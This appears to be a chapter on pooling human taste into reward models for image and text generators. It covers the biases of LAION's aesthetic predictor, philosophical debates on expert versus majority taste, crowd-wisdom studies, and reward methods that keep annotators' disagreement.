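Developers also use automatic scores to decide which pictures an image model first learns from. In 2022 LAION, a nonprofit that publishes large datasets, released a predictor that gives pictures an aesthetic score from 1 to 10. Researchers often use 6.5 as the cutoff for a high-quality picture. Developers used the predictor's scores to help select training pictures for the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested the predictor on two large art collections, including WikiArt, an online collection of mainly modern Western art.

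| Pictures in WikiArt | Number | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |
| Works by Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Works by Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |

None of the abstract paintings reached 6. Cortès, who painted realistic Paris streets, scored far higher than Picasso. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian departments. Some of these differences may be due to the type of object, since the predictor also tended to give low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects.

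Taylor and colleagues traced the scores to the people who supplied the ratings. About 60 percent of the predictor's training pictures were photographs from an English-language competition website, averaging about 210 ratings each. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures averaging 1.2 ratings each, and 50 enthusiasts gave 87 percent of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining pictures. LAION's founder chose how to combine these sources partly by his own taste.

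For many of the AI pictures, the "average" was one person's opinion. The problem lies first in how the raters were selected, and only then in how their ratings were pooled. A taste that most of the public shares can be a minority taste among competition photographers and AI enthusiasts, and a leaning common to both groups will look like agreement. The predictor had also learned mainly from photographs, so its low scores for abstract paintings may be a poor guide to how its raters would have judged them.

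The predictor was also trained only on average scores, which hide how much voters disagreed. The researchers who collected the competition photographs had kept the full spread of votes, and they found that the pictures with the most disagreement tended to be unconventional. If 40 percent of people give a photograph 9 and the other 60 percent give it 4, it averages 6 and falls below the 6.5 cutoff, while one that everybody rates 6.6 passes. The filter can therefore drop a picture that many people love and keep one that may be nobody's favorite, although Taylor and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened.

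Later developers can inherit these choices or change them. Ma and colleagues noticed that LAION's predictor strongly favored oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 newly rated pictures. They used the real pictures it scored highest in each category as their examples of high quality. The replacement may have corrected the bias towards oil paintings, but they still defined quality by a single average score.

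How much a filter removes depends on the minimum score the developer sets. At 4.5, LAION's dataset had about 1.2 billion pictures, and more than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings would have passed. At 6.5, it had about 625,000 pictures, and none of those paintings would have passed. If a generator is trained only on the stricter selection, a strong KL penalty later can't protect abstract art, because it keeps the generator close to a starting model that was trained on hardly any.

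## Arguments over whether expert taste should count for more

A filter that rejects every abstract painting gives abstract art no weight. Calling that too little requires some idea of the right weight, which experiments can't provide. Someone could accept every finding about how experts and general readers differ and still think an expert's vote should count ten times as much as anyone else's, the same, or not at all.

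Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about whether expert taste should count for more. Most of them were asking which works are good, not how much weight each person's preferences should get, so their answers need some adapting before they apply to a pooled reward.

### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that people accept the view that all tastes are equal only when two works are close in merit. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume still takes seriously the argument for equal tastes, which is that pleasure isn't a statement about the world and so can't be false. On that view, a thousand people could feel a thousand different things about one poem without any of them being mistaken.

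Hume argues that some people are in a better position than others to respond to a work. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume's true judge has this fine perception along with good sense, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste.

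Most annotators work in conditions that Hume would have thought too poor for good judgment. He wanted judges to go through any important work more than once, because a first reading involves a "flutter or hurry of thought" and because some showy works please at first but soon become dull.

Hume's five marks also don't match the credentials researchers use to pick experts. A degree in creative writing is decent evidence of practice and comparison, but weak evidence of freedom from prejudice, since a writing program can teach its own prejudices. A plumber who has read a thousand crime novels may judge them better than a professor of poetry. Hume bases the rules of art on what pleases people, and says that a supposed fault isn't a fault if it pleases them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* points out that a rule critics derive from works they already consider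 good can't be more reliable than those earlier judgments. The same limit applies to writing rules such as "show, don't tell."

The standard objection is that Hume argues in a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, earlier commentators complained that he identifies the best art by asking true judges, and identifies true judges by their liking for the best art. Later commentators reply that the five marks of a true judge break the circle, but then someone has to decide whether a critic has made the right comparisons, and someone else has to vouch for that person. Hume answers that whether a critic has the marks is a question of fact, even if it is hard to settle.

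HPSv3 selected its annotators circularly, admitting only those who agreed with professional artists. A test closer to the wine story would be to plant a flaw in a text, such as an accidental change of narrator, and see who notices. Even that might not settle much, since the chord experiment suggested that people may perceive more without liking different things.

Hume also relies on the test of time. He argues that fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. Cutting's study of Impressionist paintings suggests that fame may partly sustain itself. Meskin and colleagues answered with the Kinkade experiment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) notes that the rise in liking for Millais was not statistically significant.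 The experiment is therefore better evidence that exposure reduces liking for bad paintings than that it increases liking for good ones. Developers also can't apply the test of time to a poem that a model has just written.

Hume expects even good judges to disagree sometimes without any of them being at fault. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader likes brevity and another ornament, and people enjoy characters who resemble those of their own age and country. No standard can decide between such preferences, and Hume thinks a critic is wrong to approve of only one kind of writing. His theory therefore lets experts rank Milton above Ogilby, but not Horace above Ovid. A generator trained by a panel of excellent fifty-year-old judges could offer Tacitus to everyone and serve twenty-year-olds poorly, even if no judge had made a mistake.

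Some interpreters of Hume avoid this problem by treating his true judges as ideal figures who never disagree. Others think he meant real people with unavoidable leanings, and developers can hire only real people.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposes a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1863). The more valuable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all of the people who know both and can enjoy both. If these people disagree, the majority's judgment is final. A fool's disagreement with Socrates doesn't count under this test, because the fool knows only one side of the question.

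Mill applied his test to kinds of pleasure and ways of life, but it is easy to extend to pairs of poems. It doesn't automatically favor experts. A critic who has never enjoyed a romance novel fails it, as does a romance reader who has never enjoyed Joyce. Some of the best-qualified judges might be people who have no training but read widely.

Mill's argument is weakest when he explains why some people who know both pleasures choose the easier one. He says that they have given in to temptation, or have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure through disuse. That may be true of some of them, but if choosing the easier pleasure is taken as proof of lost capacity, no choice could count against Mill's ranking. A fair version would first establish that someone enjoys difficult poems, then ask whether they prefer them to easier ones.

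Mill's majority rule would also override dissent among competent judges, as a vote among the public would. The creative-writing experts, for example, chose AI prose in 27 percent of their judgments of quality, which is too many for "almost all" to have agreed.

However, Mill also insists that everyone's happiness counts equally. His competent judges decide which pleasures are better, but they get no extra share of them. A follower of Mill could agree with experts that a difficult poem is better than an easy one and still give most readers the easy one, if those readers would get nothing from the difficult one.

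### Why a contented reader should care

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why a reader who is perfectly happy with easy poems should care what Hume's ideal critics prefer. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010) describes his answer, which is that following the critics would bring the reader more aesthetic pleasure. Jeffrey Wieand, who doubts that people can change their taste much, replied that we instead learn from the critics' verdicts what sort of people we are, though a contented reader could be indifferent to that.

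Levinson's answer is stronger, but it depends on how often people come to enjoy what the critics enjoy. Say the reader would rate an easy poem 5 out of 7 and a difficult one 3, but would rate the difficult one 7 after learning to appreciate it. If the chance of learning to appreciate it is p, the expected rating of the difficult poem is 3 + 4p, which exceeds 5 only when p is above one half. This calculation leaves out the time spent learning, which might be an afternoon or several years.

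Learning can also spoil the easy poem. Hume himself says that greatly inferior work gives pain to someone used to the best. The 2010 essay compares such a person to the rare women whose eyes have four types of color receptor instead of three. They can see differences that others miss, so a wall that looks evenly painted to everyone else may look blotchy to them. Against this, the art experts in van Paasschen and colleagues' study liked the works more than novices did, so training doesn't seem to sour people on art in general. (People who like art more are also more likely to become experts.)

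The essay concludes that a standard of taste is useful for predicting what a person could enjoy, and becomes less useful the more people vary. If ratings of a singer form two peaks, as the essay imagines for the early Britney Spears, any single standard would dismiss a large group. By this reasoning, critics should be a better guide to works where most taste is shared than to abstract painting, where most of it is private. But those surveys measured what people like now, not what they might learn to like. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work, because their character and life history affect how they appreciate it.

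Taste may matter for reasons other than the pleasure it brings. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers to perfect his taste, but Oliver hesitates because he might lose his attachment to the things he loves. Levinson had similarly worried about losing a distinctive "aesthetic personality", and suggested that perfected critics could still differ in their histories, in their choices among equally good works and in how they experience those works. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, objects that Levinson defines this personality as a set of preferences, so different histories and experiences can't make it distinctive.

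Riggle isn't sure that being distinctive matters anyway. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas calls a world where everyone likes the same things a nightmare, but Riggle points out that if people did love the same things, every room and every song would delight them. Oliver stands to lose love, and would lose it even if thousands of people shared his taste. The argument doesn't require Oliver to think the critic is wrong about Mozart.

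A person can defer to an expert about quality without changing what they enjoy. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, discusses a novel by Rebecca West in which Miss Beevor believes that her pupil Cordelia is a musical genius, until a better-qualified judge hears the girl play and is angry. Fileva thinks a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would conclude that Cordelia is no genius. But she could accept that and still love hearing Cordelia play. The expert's answer should probably replace Miss Beevor's when a developer asks which performance is better, but it shouldn't when the developer is choosing what to play for her.

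### Class and preference

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was much more suspicious of experts. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys conducted in France in the 1960s to argue that taste marks social class. For example, people with more education and higher-status parents tended to prefer Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while *The Blue Danube* was more popular among workers. He argued that families and schools pass on the ability to appreciate prestigious art, and that people who have this ability treat it as a natural gift and use it to set themselves apart.

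If Bourdieu is right, giving extra weight to experts who went to similar schools, as the creative writers did, would turn a social advantage into a technical standard. But a taste learned at school can still be good, since schools also teach people to notice things that others miss. His account is a reason to check experts' judgments against something besides other experts, but not to ignore them.

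One could argue that liking is only a preference, so everyone's should count the same. Van der Berg's *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* surveys theories on which a work's aesthetic value is its power to please. In the simplest version, each person sets their own standard, though few philosophers find this attractive. In the most popular version, Hume's true judges set one standard for everyone. Mohan Matthen proposes a middle position, in which the standard comes from the culture that produced the work, because people learn how to enjoy a culture's art. On this view, a panel from one country would be the wrong judge of another country's songs, however expert its members were.

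If liking is purely personal, neither experts nor the majority have authority over other people's enjoyment, so this view supports a pooled reward less than it first appears to. *value realism and idiosyncrasy* quotes an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, in which Ronnie loves dancing and so has a reason to go to a party, while Bradley hates dancing and has a reason to stay away. A vote among their friends would be a poor way to decide whether both should go. Equal votes make sense when people have to share one result, but that doesn't mean they should share one.

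### What people in 19 countries believe

In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) conclude that most people don't think their own judgments of beauty hold for everyone. Philosophers have often assumed instead that ordinary people treat beauty as something a person can be right or wrong about. Cova and colleagues tested this assumption with more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Studies of this type describe two people who disagree about whether something is beautiful, and ask whether one of them is correct, both are, or neither is. Most people answered that neither is correct, though the results varied between countries.

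The philosopher Nick Zangwill objected that someone can say something true without being right, if being right means having good grounds, as when a person correctly guesses that it is raining. Cova therefore ran a further study asking who had said something true. This time 40 percent said only one person had, and 39 percent said both had. When the disagreement was about whether an object was made of steel, 71 percent said only one had. People's answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording, but even with the new wording, people didn't judge beauty the way they judged a plain fact.

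Filippo Contesi and colleagues raise a different objection, that surveys record only what people say about taste. Philosophers who think common sense is realist, meaning that it treats some judgments of beauty as correct whatever anyone thinks, usually point to how people behave. For example, people argue about films in a way they don't argue about whether broccoli tastes nice, and they may do so even while saying there's no accounting for taste.

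The survey weakens the argument that realism deserves the benefit of the doubt because everyone already believes it. None of these results could show whether realism is true, since most people might be wrong about the nature of beauty, as they might be about the nature of time.

People who deny that there are facts about beauty still think judgments of it can go wrong. When someone on drugs judged the Eiffel Tower beautiful, Cova's participants were less willing to call the judgment true. In another study, most people agreed that it makes sense to distinguish good taste from bad, though some defined good taste as whatever matched their own. So a developer can correct for the influence of a sponsor's logo or a hurried glance without first settling whether there are facts about beauty, as long as the judges would reject their choices if they knew what had caused them.

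### Judging for oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by James Andow, who found that people are less willing to accept someone else's word about beauty than about size or price. Their views on whether beauty is objective did not affect this reluctance.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020) that people looking at a painting try to judge it correctly, but what they value is the activity of looking and working it out. Someone doing a crossword also wants the right answers, but looking them up would spoil the puzzle. On this view, an expert can be entirely reliable and still be the wrong person to decide what others get to see. Experts are more useful when they point out something that others can then look for. A generator that discards everything experts dislike, or everything the majority dislikes, leaves its users less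 to work out for themselves.

Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how people with rich and subtle values come to adopt a simplified version of them, often a number supplied by an institution. For example, someone takes up running for health and pleasure but ends up pursuing a higher step count. When a generator is trained on a reward, the danger is to the people around it, since the generator had no richer values to lose. Developers may come to treat a higher score as what they mean by a better picture, and illustrators may start making whatever scores well. Replacing the public's votes with experts' votes wouldn't help, because experts' subtle reasons would also be reduced to a single number.

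### Accuracy, use and fairness

A group's taste might deserve weight for at least three reasons. Its members may judge more accurately, they may be the people who will use the output, or fairness may require that someone serve them. People who say a reward underweights expert taste often don't make clear which reason they mean, and the reasons can favor different people.

Accuracy justifies extra weight only where some answers are better than others. Experts may be better at telling whether a passage captures Alice Munro's style, or whether a striking image will seem tacky by next month. But when the majority hasn't made a mistake and just has different taste, experts' accuracy is no reason to give them more weight. Accuracy can also be a reason to give more weight to people without credentials. Hume says a critic from another age or nation must adopt the point of view of the audience a speech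 was written for. Long-time fans of a genre already have that point of view, and professional critics may be bad at imagining it.

If a product's users are the people whose preferences should count, a judge's training is relevant only when the users are trained too. Novelists should have a large say in a tool for novelists, and children in a generator of bedtime stories, though parents who have to read the stories aloud might also deserve a say. Paid annotators who will never use the product should count only as stand-ins for people who will. It isn't always clear who the user is, because a novelist chooses sentences that thousands of other people will read.

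Fairness matters most to people whose preferences lose every time. Experts can appeal to it as a small group with unusual taste, but that claim doesn't depend on their taste being good, and it is no stronger than the claim of people who love pictures of glowing cottages. The obligation to be fair also varies. A company that sells one style of picture owes less to people who dislike that style than a public library owes to its readers, and a model that most publishers and schools rely on is closer to the library.

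Suppose a library displays one generated poem each week. Of its 100 regular visitors, 70 like rhymed poems best, 20 like nonsense verse and 10 like difficult unrhymed poems. The librarians ask three local poets which kind is the best work, and they all choose the difficult unrhymed kind. The table shows how a year might go if the library acted on one reason alone.

| Reason for weight | Rhymed | Nonsense | Difficult |
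|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the poets decide | 0 weeks | 0 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Use: visitors vote every week | 52 weeks | 0 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Fairness: groups take turns in proportion to size | 36 weeks | 11 weeks | 5 weeks |

The 20 people who like nonsense verse get nothing under either of the first two policies. They outnumber the visitors who like difficult poems by two to one, but no expert shares their taste. Hiring more poets would help them only if some of those poets liked nonsense verse.

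If each visitor could have a separate poem, everyone could get the kind they like, and use and fairness would no longer conflict. The poets might still think 90 of the visitors were missing something. Whether the poets should act on that depends on Levinson's bet, which the library could test by lending people a few difficult poems and asking them again in a month.

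## Tests of pooling opinions on matters of taste

A library that chooses a poem for each visitor individually still has to choose one for a newcomer, and it could go by what other visitors enjoyed. Pooling of this kind has a long record on questions of fact, going back to Francis Galton's 1907 report on a crowd that guessed the weight of an ox. An average of many guesses tends to beat a single guess because people's errors partly cancel. With taste, however, the right answer for each visitor is how much that visitor will enjoy the poem, so the same average can be right for one person and wrong for another.

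### What a crowd adds

In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2017) propose a model of when other people's opinions help someone predict their own enjoyment. The gain depends on how similar the crowd's tastes are to the person's own, how diverse the crowd is, and how clearly people can tell what they like ("taste discrimination").

Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, give the model's formula for the average squared error when an adviser's ratings serve as predictions of a listener's:

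$$\text{error} = (M_a - M_l)^2 + (\sigma_a - \rho\,\sigma_l)^2 + (1 - \rho^2)\,\sigma_l^2$$

M is a person's mean rating, σ is the standard deviation of their ratings, and ρ is the correlation between the adviser's (a) and the listener's (l) ratings. The first part is large if one of them gives higher ratings on average. The second is large if the adviser's ratings vary too much given how weakly they correlate with the listener's. The third remains because the two like different things.

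Suppose people rate songs from 0 to 100 with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.3. The last column assumes bell-shaped ratings.

| Prediction | Error from too much variation | Error from different likings | Total | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other person's ratings | 196 | 364 | 560 | 60% |
| The same middling rating for every song | 0 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
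| Average of ten people | 5 | 303 | 308 | 66% |
| Average of a very large crowd | 0 | 280 | 280 | 68% |

Using one stranger's ratings to predict how much someone will like each song is less accurate than predicting a middling rating for every song, because other people don't share most of the stranger's strong likes and dislikes. Averaging the ratings of ten people removes 90 percent of the error that averaging any number of people could remove. Diversity also helps, because averaging can't cancel out quirks that the raters share.

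However, most of this improvement comes from making the predictions less extreme, which doesn't change which of two songs ranks higher. A pooled reward mainly has to get the order right, and accuracy on that rises from 60 to 68 percent.

IESE Insight's *Taste Test* describes two experiments from a research paper. In one, 108 people listened to many kinds of music and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, and then watched and rated them a week later. In both experiments, simple averages of other participants' judgments predicted a person's taste. Ten to 15 opinions could be enough if the crowd had a good balance of similarity and diversity.

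Almost any outside opinion helps someone who barely knows a kind of music, while someone who knows it well does better with advisers of similar taste. People seem to act on this already. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011) reports four studies of musical choices in which people with sharper taste discrimination sought out a similar adviser instead of the majority's opinion, and less discriminating people did so less.

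### When to follow the mainstream

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, worked out how much experience a person needs before following similar people becomes worthwhile. They used ratings of the same 100 jokes by 14,000 internet users, randomly divided into communities of 250. For each user, they used only 5 to 75 of the ratings and tested how well several strategies could predict which of two other jokes the user had found funnier.

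Copying a random member of the community was right for about 54 percent of pairs, so these people shared only a little of their sense of humor. The plain average of the whole community did better, but two other strategies overtook it once ratings of about 15 jokes were known. One weighted everybody by how similar their ratings had been to the user's, and the other averaged the ten most similar people. With the fewest known ratings, the best strategy for more than four-fifths of users was either the plain average or an average that left out only people with seemingly opposite taste. With 75 jokes, these two were best for 10 percent of users.

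Similarity takes so long to become useful because a few jokes give a poor estimate of it. When two people's tastes are unrelated, their correlation over ten jokes will typically be off by about 0.33. That is more than twice the standard deviation of the similarities that Analytis and colleagues measured over all 100 jokes, which was 0.13. Among 249 strangers with unrelated tastes, the best match over ten jokes would typically show a correlation of about 0.8 by chance. This helps explain why copying the single most similar person was almost never the best strategy. Even with 75 jokes, groups of about 30 similar people worked best, and with few jokes the best size was about 100.

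These are averages, and users differed widely. The plain average predicted more than 70 percent of choices for the most mainstream users, but did worse than a coin flip for users whose taste ran against the crowd's. For those users, the ten most similar people predicted choices better even after a few jokes. Some mainstream users never gained from relying on similar people, because everyone else was about equally similar to them. A developer who reports only a reward model's average accuracy could miss that it is worse than guessing for some users, so Analytis and colleagues recommend checking results person by person.

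The figure of 15 may not apply to poems or pictures, since it comes from one set of jokes and from the unusually patient users who rated all of them. It also counts jokes that everyone in the community had rated. Users of a generator mostly see outputs that nobody else has seen, so a developer would need to show many users some of the same outputs before comparing their tastes this way.

### Blending liking with a guess about the public

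Fujisaki and colleagues asked whether one person could provide some of the benefit of averaging a crowd's opinions. They had 543 Japanese adults each rate five of 25 paintings by how much they would like to hang them on a wall, then estimate how much average people would. A separate group of 56 students rated how much they liked 24 songs, then estimated how much average people would like them. The researchers averaged each person's two answers for each item and tested how well the result predicted other participants' own liking.

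The blend predicted better than people's own liking in both studies. The table splits the error for the songs into the same three parts as before, using the midpoints of the ranges the paper reports.

| Predictor of another person's liking | Different means | Too much variation | Different likings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own liking | 149 | 255 | 464 | 869 |
| Guess about the public | 112 | 125 | 460 | 696 |
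| Average of the two | 111 | 117 | 443 | 671 |

Blending reduced the total error by about 23 percent, but it reduced the part due to differences in taste by less than 5 percent. The method would therefore improve star ratings much more than votes between two outputs. For paintings, it reduced the total error by only about 10 percent. People's guesses about others' ratings were less accurate alone than their own ratings, because they overestimated how much the public would like the paintings. On average, they rated their own wish to hang the paintings at about 22 out of 100 and guessed about 36 for other people.

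One person's blend was about as useful as the opinions of 1.4 people for paintings and 1.9 for songs, so asking a second person would still be slightly better. Blending helped most when the person had unusual taste, even though such people were worse at guessing the average.

That last result makes blending a risky way to collect training data. An annotator with unusual taste predicts other people's preferences better by reporting something closer to the average, but the data then contains less information about the minority taste. A developer who wants both kinds of information should store the two answers separately.

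### Minorities who know something

Nobody in these studies could be mistaken about what they liked. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) deals with questions that have a right answer but that most people get wrong. Most participants said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, presumably because they knew it as a large historic city. The capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure.

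Their method also asks people to predict how others will vote, and picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. Suppose people know that 90 percent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would if it weren't, and they start out thinking the two cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to say yes puts the chance that it is the capital at 60 percent, and so expects 78 percent of people to say yes. Someone inclined to say no puts the chance at 20 percent and expects 66 percent. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60 percent actually say yes, while the average prediction is about 73 percent. "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted, so the method picks "no".

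Across 490 questions of several kinds, the surprisingly popular method made 21 percent fewer errors than majority vote. In one test, art professionals and lay people sorted 90 twentieth-century artworks into price categories and predicted what share of their own group would choose a price above $30,000. Both groups leaned heavily towards low prices. This is sensible for any one judge, since expensive works are rare, but a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method effectively lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50 percent to about 25 percent, and it matched real prices better than majority vote in both groups.

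This makes it one of the few ways of counting votes that can correct a bias most judges share, provided some judges know better and people can predict fairly well how others will vote. It worked less well on a general knowledge quiz, where it reduced errors by only 14 percent. Participants mostly predicted nearly even splits, which gave the method few chances to overturn the majority.

A price is a fact, but Prelec and colleagues also propose the method for panels that judge artistic merit. It works there only if all the panel members are trying to answer the same question. In the earlier office example, nine colleagues like chocolate cake and three like liquorice. If everyone knows the split, the votes match the predictions and neither cake is surprisingly popular. If people misjudge the split, the cake whose support they underestimated wins.

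People are likely to overestimate how many others share their preferences. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a study in which students were asked to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61 percent of others would agree, while those who refused predicted 30 percent. If both groups of colleagues overestimate their own side by ten points, the chocolate lovers predict 85 percent for chocolate and the liquorice lovers predict 65 percent. Chocolate then gets 75 percent of the votes, less than the average prediction of 80 percent, so liquorice wins with 25 percent, even though the chocolate lovers made no mistake about what they like.

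The same difficulty applies to experts. A novelist may prefer a strange passage but expect most readers to choose the smooth one. The novelist may have noticed a fault in the smooth passage that those readers missed, or may just like strange prose. The vote and the prediction would be the same in either case.

### Measuring competence from agreement

Cultural consensus theory takes a different approach to finding knowledgeable judges, inferring each one's competence from how often they agree with the others. In the standard version that McCoy and Prelec describe, people answer true-or-false questions about their group's shared beliefs, and each person either knows an answer or guesses. If D is the chance that a judge knows the answer (ignoring differences in difficulty), two judges agree whenever both know it, and half of the remaining time:

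$$\text{agreement} = D_1 D_2 + \frac{1 - D_1 D_2}{2}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86 percent of questions, Ana and Carl on 77 percent, and Ben and Carl on 74 percent. The products of each pair's competences must then be 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The only positive solution is 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Carl, and finding it requires no answer key.

In the experiment on AI and human prose, the experts' 70 percent agreement implies an average competence of about 0.63 under the formula, and the general readers' 54 percent implies about 0.28. Each expert's vote should then count for about two and a half times as much as a general reader's. But this assumes that everyone was trying to identify the same better passage. If each group had its own standard, the figures would instead measure how uniform each group's taste was.

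Two people who guess at random agree half the time, so in this model no two people should agree much less often than that. If people from different groups consistently agree less than half the time, that suggests the groups have opposed standards. In the three-image example, people from different groups never agree. In the prose experiment, experts chose the AI passage 27 percent of the time and general readers 57 percent. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, an expert and a general reader would agree on about 47 percent of pairs. This is weak evidence of two standards, because 47 percent is only slightly below half and the true figure would be higher if both groups tended to like the same passages.

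Prelec and colleagues cite a version of the theory by Anders and Batchelder that allows several consensus answers in one population. This version suits divided tastes better because people who disagree with the largest group no longer have to count as poor judges.

### New users, regular users and questions of craft

The joke simulations suggest starting with the pooled score when a person's taste is unknown. *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) reports that taking advice from both professional critics and amateurs can improve choices further, so the pool should probably include both.

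A developer can learn whether a new user's taste is mainstream sooner than which other users they resemble, because the first question takes one estimate instead of hundreds. Suppose the pooled score correctly predicts 65 percent of a mainstream user's choices and 40 percent of an unusual user's. After 15 choices, flagging every user with fewer than eight correct predictions would catch 79 percent of the unusual users, but also 11 percent of the mainstream ones. If only one user in ten is unusual, more than half of those flagged would be mainstream, so a flag is a reason to ask more questions before changing what the user sees. A user's choices in other domains may also help, since Chen (2022) found that people with typical taste in images tend to have typical taste in sounds.

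Once a user has made a few dozen choices, pooling over similar people is likely to work better than averaging over everyone, except for mainstream users, for whom the plain average already works well. In the joke results, groups of dozens did better than a single closest match. Rewards learned separately for each user have the same shortage of data at the start.

Judges may, however, converge on the answer to a question of craft, such as whether a story's narrator changes by accident or whether a picture contains the object the user asked for. When they do, it makes sense to give more weight to judges who agree with other careful judges, and to ask people to predict the vote when many are likely to miss something. The question has to be this specific because, when asked "Which passage is better?", one annotator may look for faults while another reports a preference, and neither the surprisingly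 popular method nor the standard consensus model can identify which an annotator did.

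## Reward methods that keep disagreement

Developers can preserve disagreement among annotators even when they can't tell what causes it. They can learn several scores for each output, change the voting rule, or learn a separate reward for each person. These methods address different faults, and some that protect a minority do so by producing the compromise that nobody ranks first.

### A spread of scores

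Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda theorem, also proposed a reward model that gives each output a range of scores. They call this distributional preference learning. In the simpler of two versions, each output has a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

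where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A wide curve means that people disagree about the output. It stays wide however much data the developer collects, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of evidence.

The method was tested on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation in scores that came from the answers themselves was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness votes, 0.77 for one trained on harmlessness votes, and 0.53 for one trained on both with no record of which was which. A similar drop could warn a developer who had unknowingly mixed people's judgments on two different questions about pictures.

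The method can be worse at showing which outputs divide people. In the earlier three-image example, the simpler image wins every pair by 20 votes to 10. The formula can reproduce those votes almost exactly by giving the simple image a wide curve and the other two narrow curves that nearly coincide. It can fit them equally well by giving the complex image the wide curve. People disagree just as much about the simple image as about the complex one, but the formula treats their liking for one image as unrelated to their liking for the other.

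A developer also has to decide how to use the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, one version of their model then scored the harmful answer higher 13 percent of the time, down from 32 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. This caution makes sense when a bad answer can hurt someone. Applied to art, it would mark down everything that some people dislike, and in the example it would choose the medium image because nobody rates that below 6. Scoring by a high value in the range would favor images that somebody loves, but it still wouldn't identify whom to show them to.

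### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide annotators into groups and train the generator for whichever group it currently serves worst. Nobody has to label the groups. The algorithm starts with a rough reward for each group, estimates which group each annotator's choices fit, refits the rewards, and repeats. The generator then maximizes

$$\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] \;-\; w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

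where r_u is group u's reward and w is the KL weight.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the error a pooled reward makes about a group. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the annotators and ε measures how distinct its preferences are. For two equally distinct groups, the bound is 1.8 times as large for one with 10 percent of the annotators as for one with half of them.

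In one experiment, most of the simulated judges preferred positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority preferred short reviews and didn't care about tone. A small language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't learn to keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method does better, both in this experiment and with a larger model. But a short, positive review fully satisfies both groups, so the conflict was easy to resolve.

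The three-image example has no such solution. If the developer knows people's ratings, the maximin rule (which maximizes the lowest group's result) always produces the medium image, because it gives both groups a 6. An even mix of simple and complex images would give each group an average of only 5. The rule prevents the twenty from outvoting the ten, but gives everyone their second choice. It also ignores group size, so one person who liked complexity could move the other twenty-nine from a 7 to a 6.

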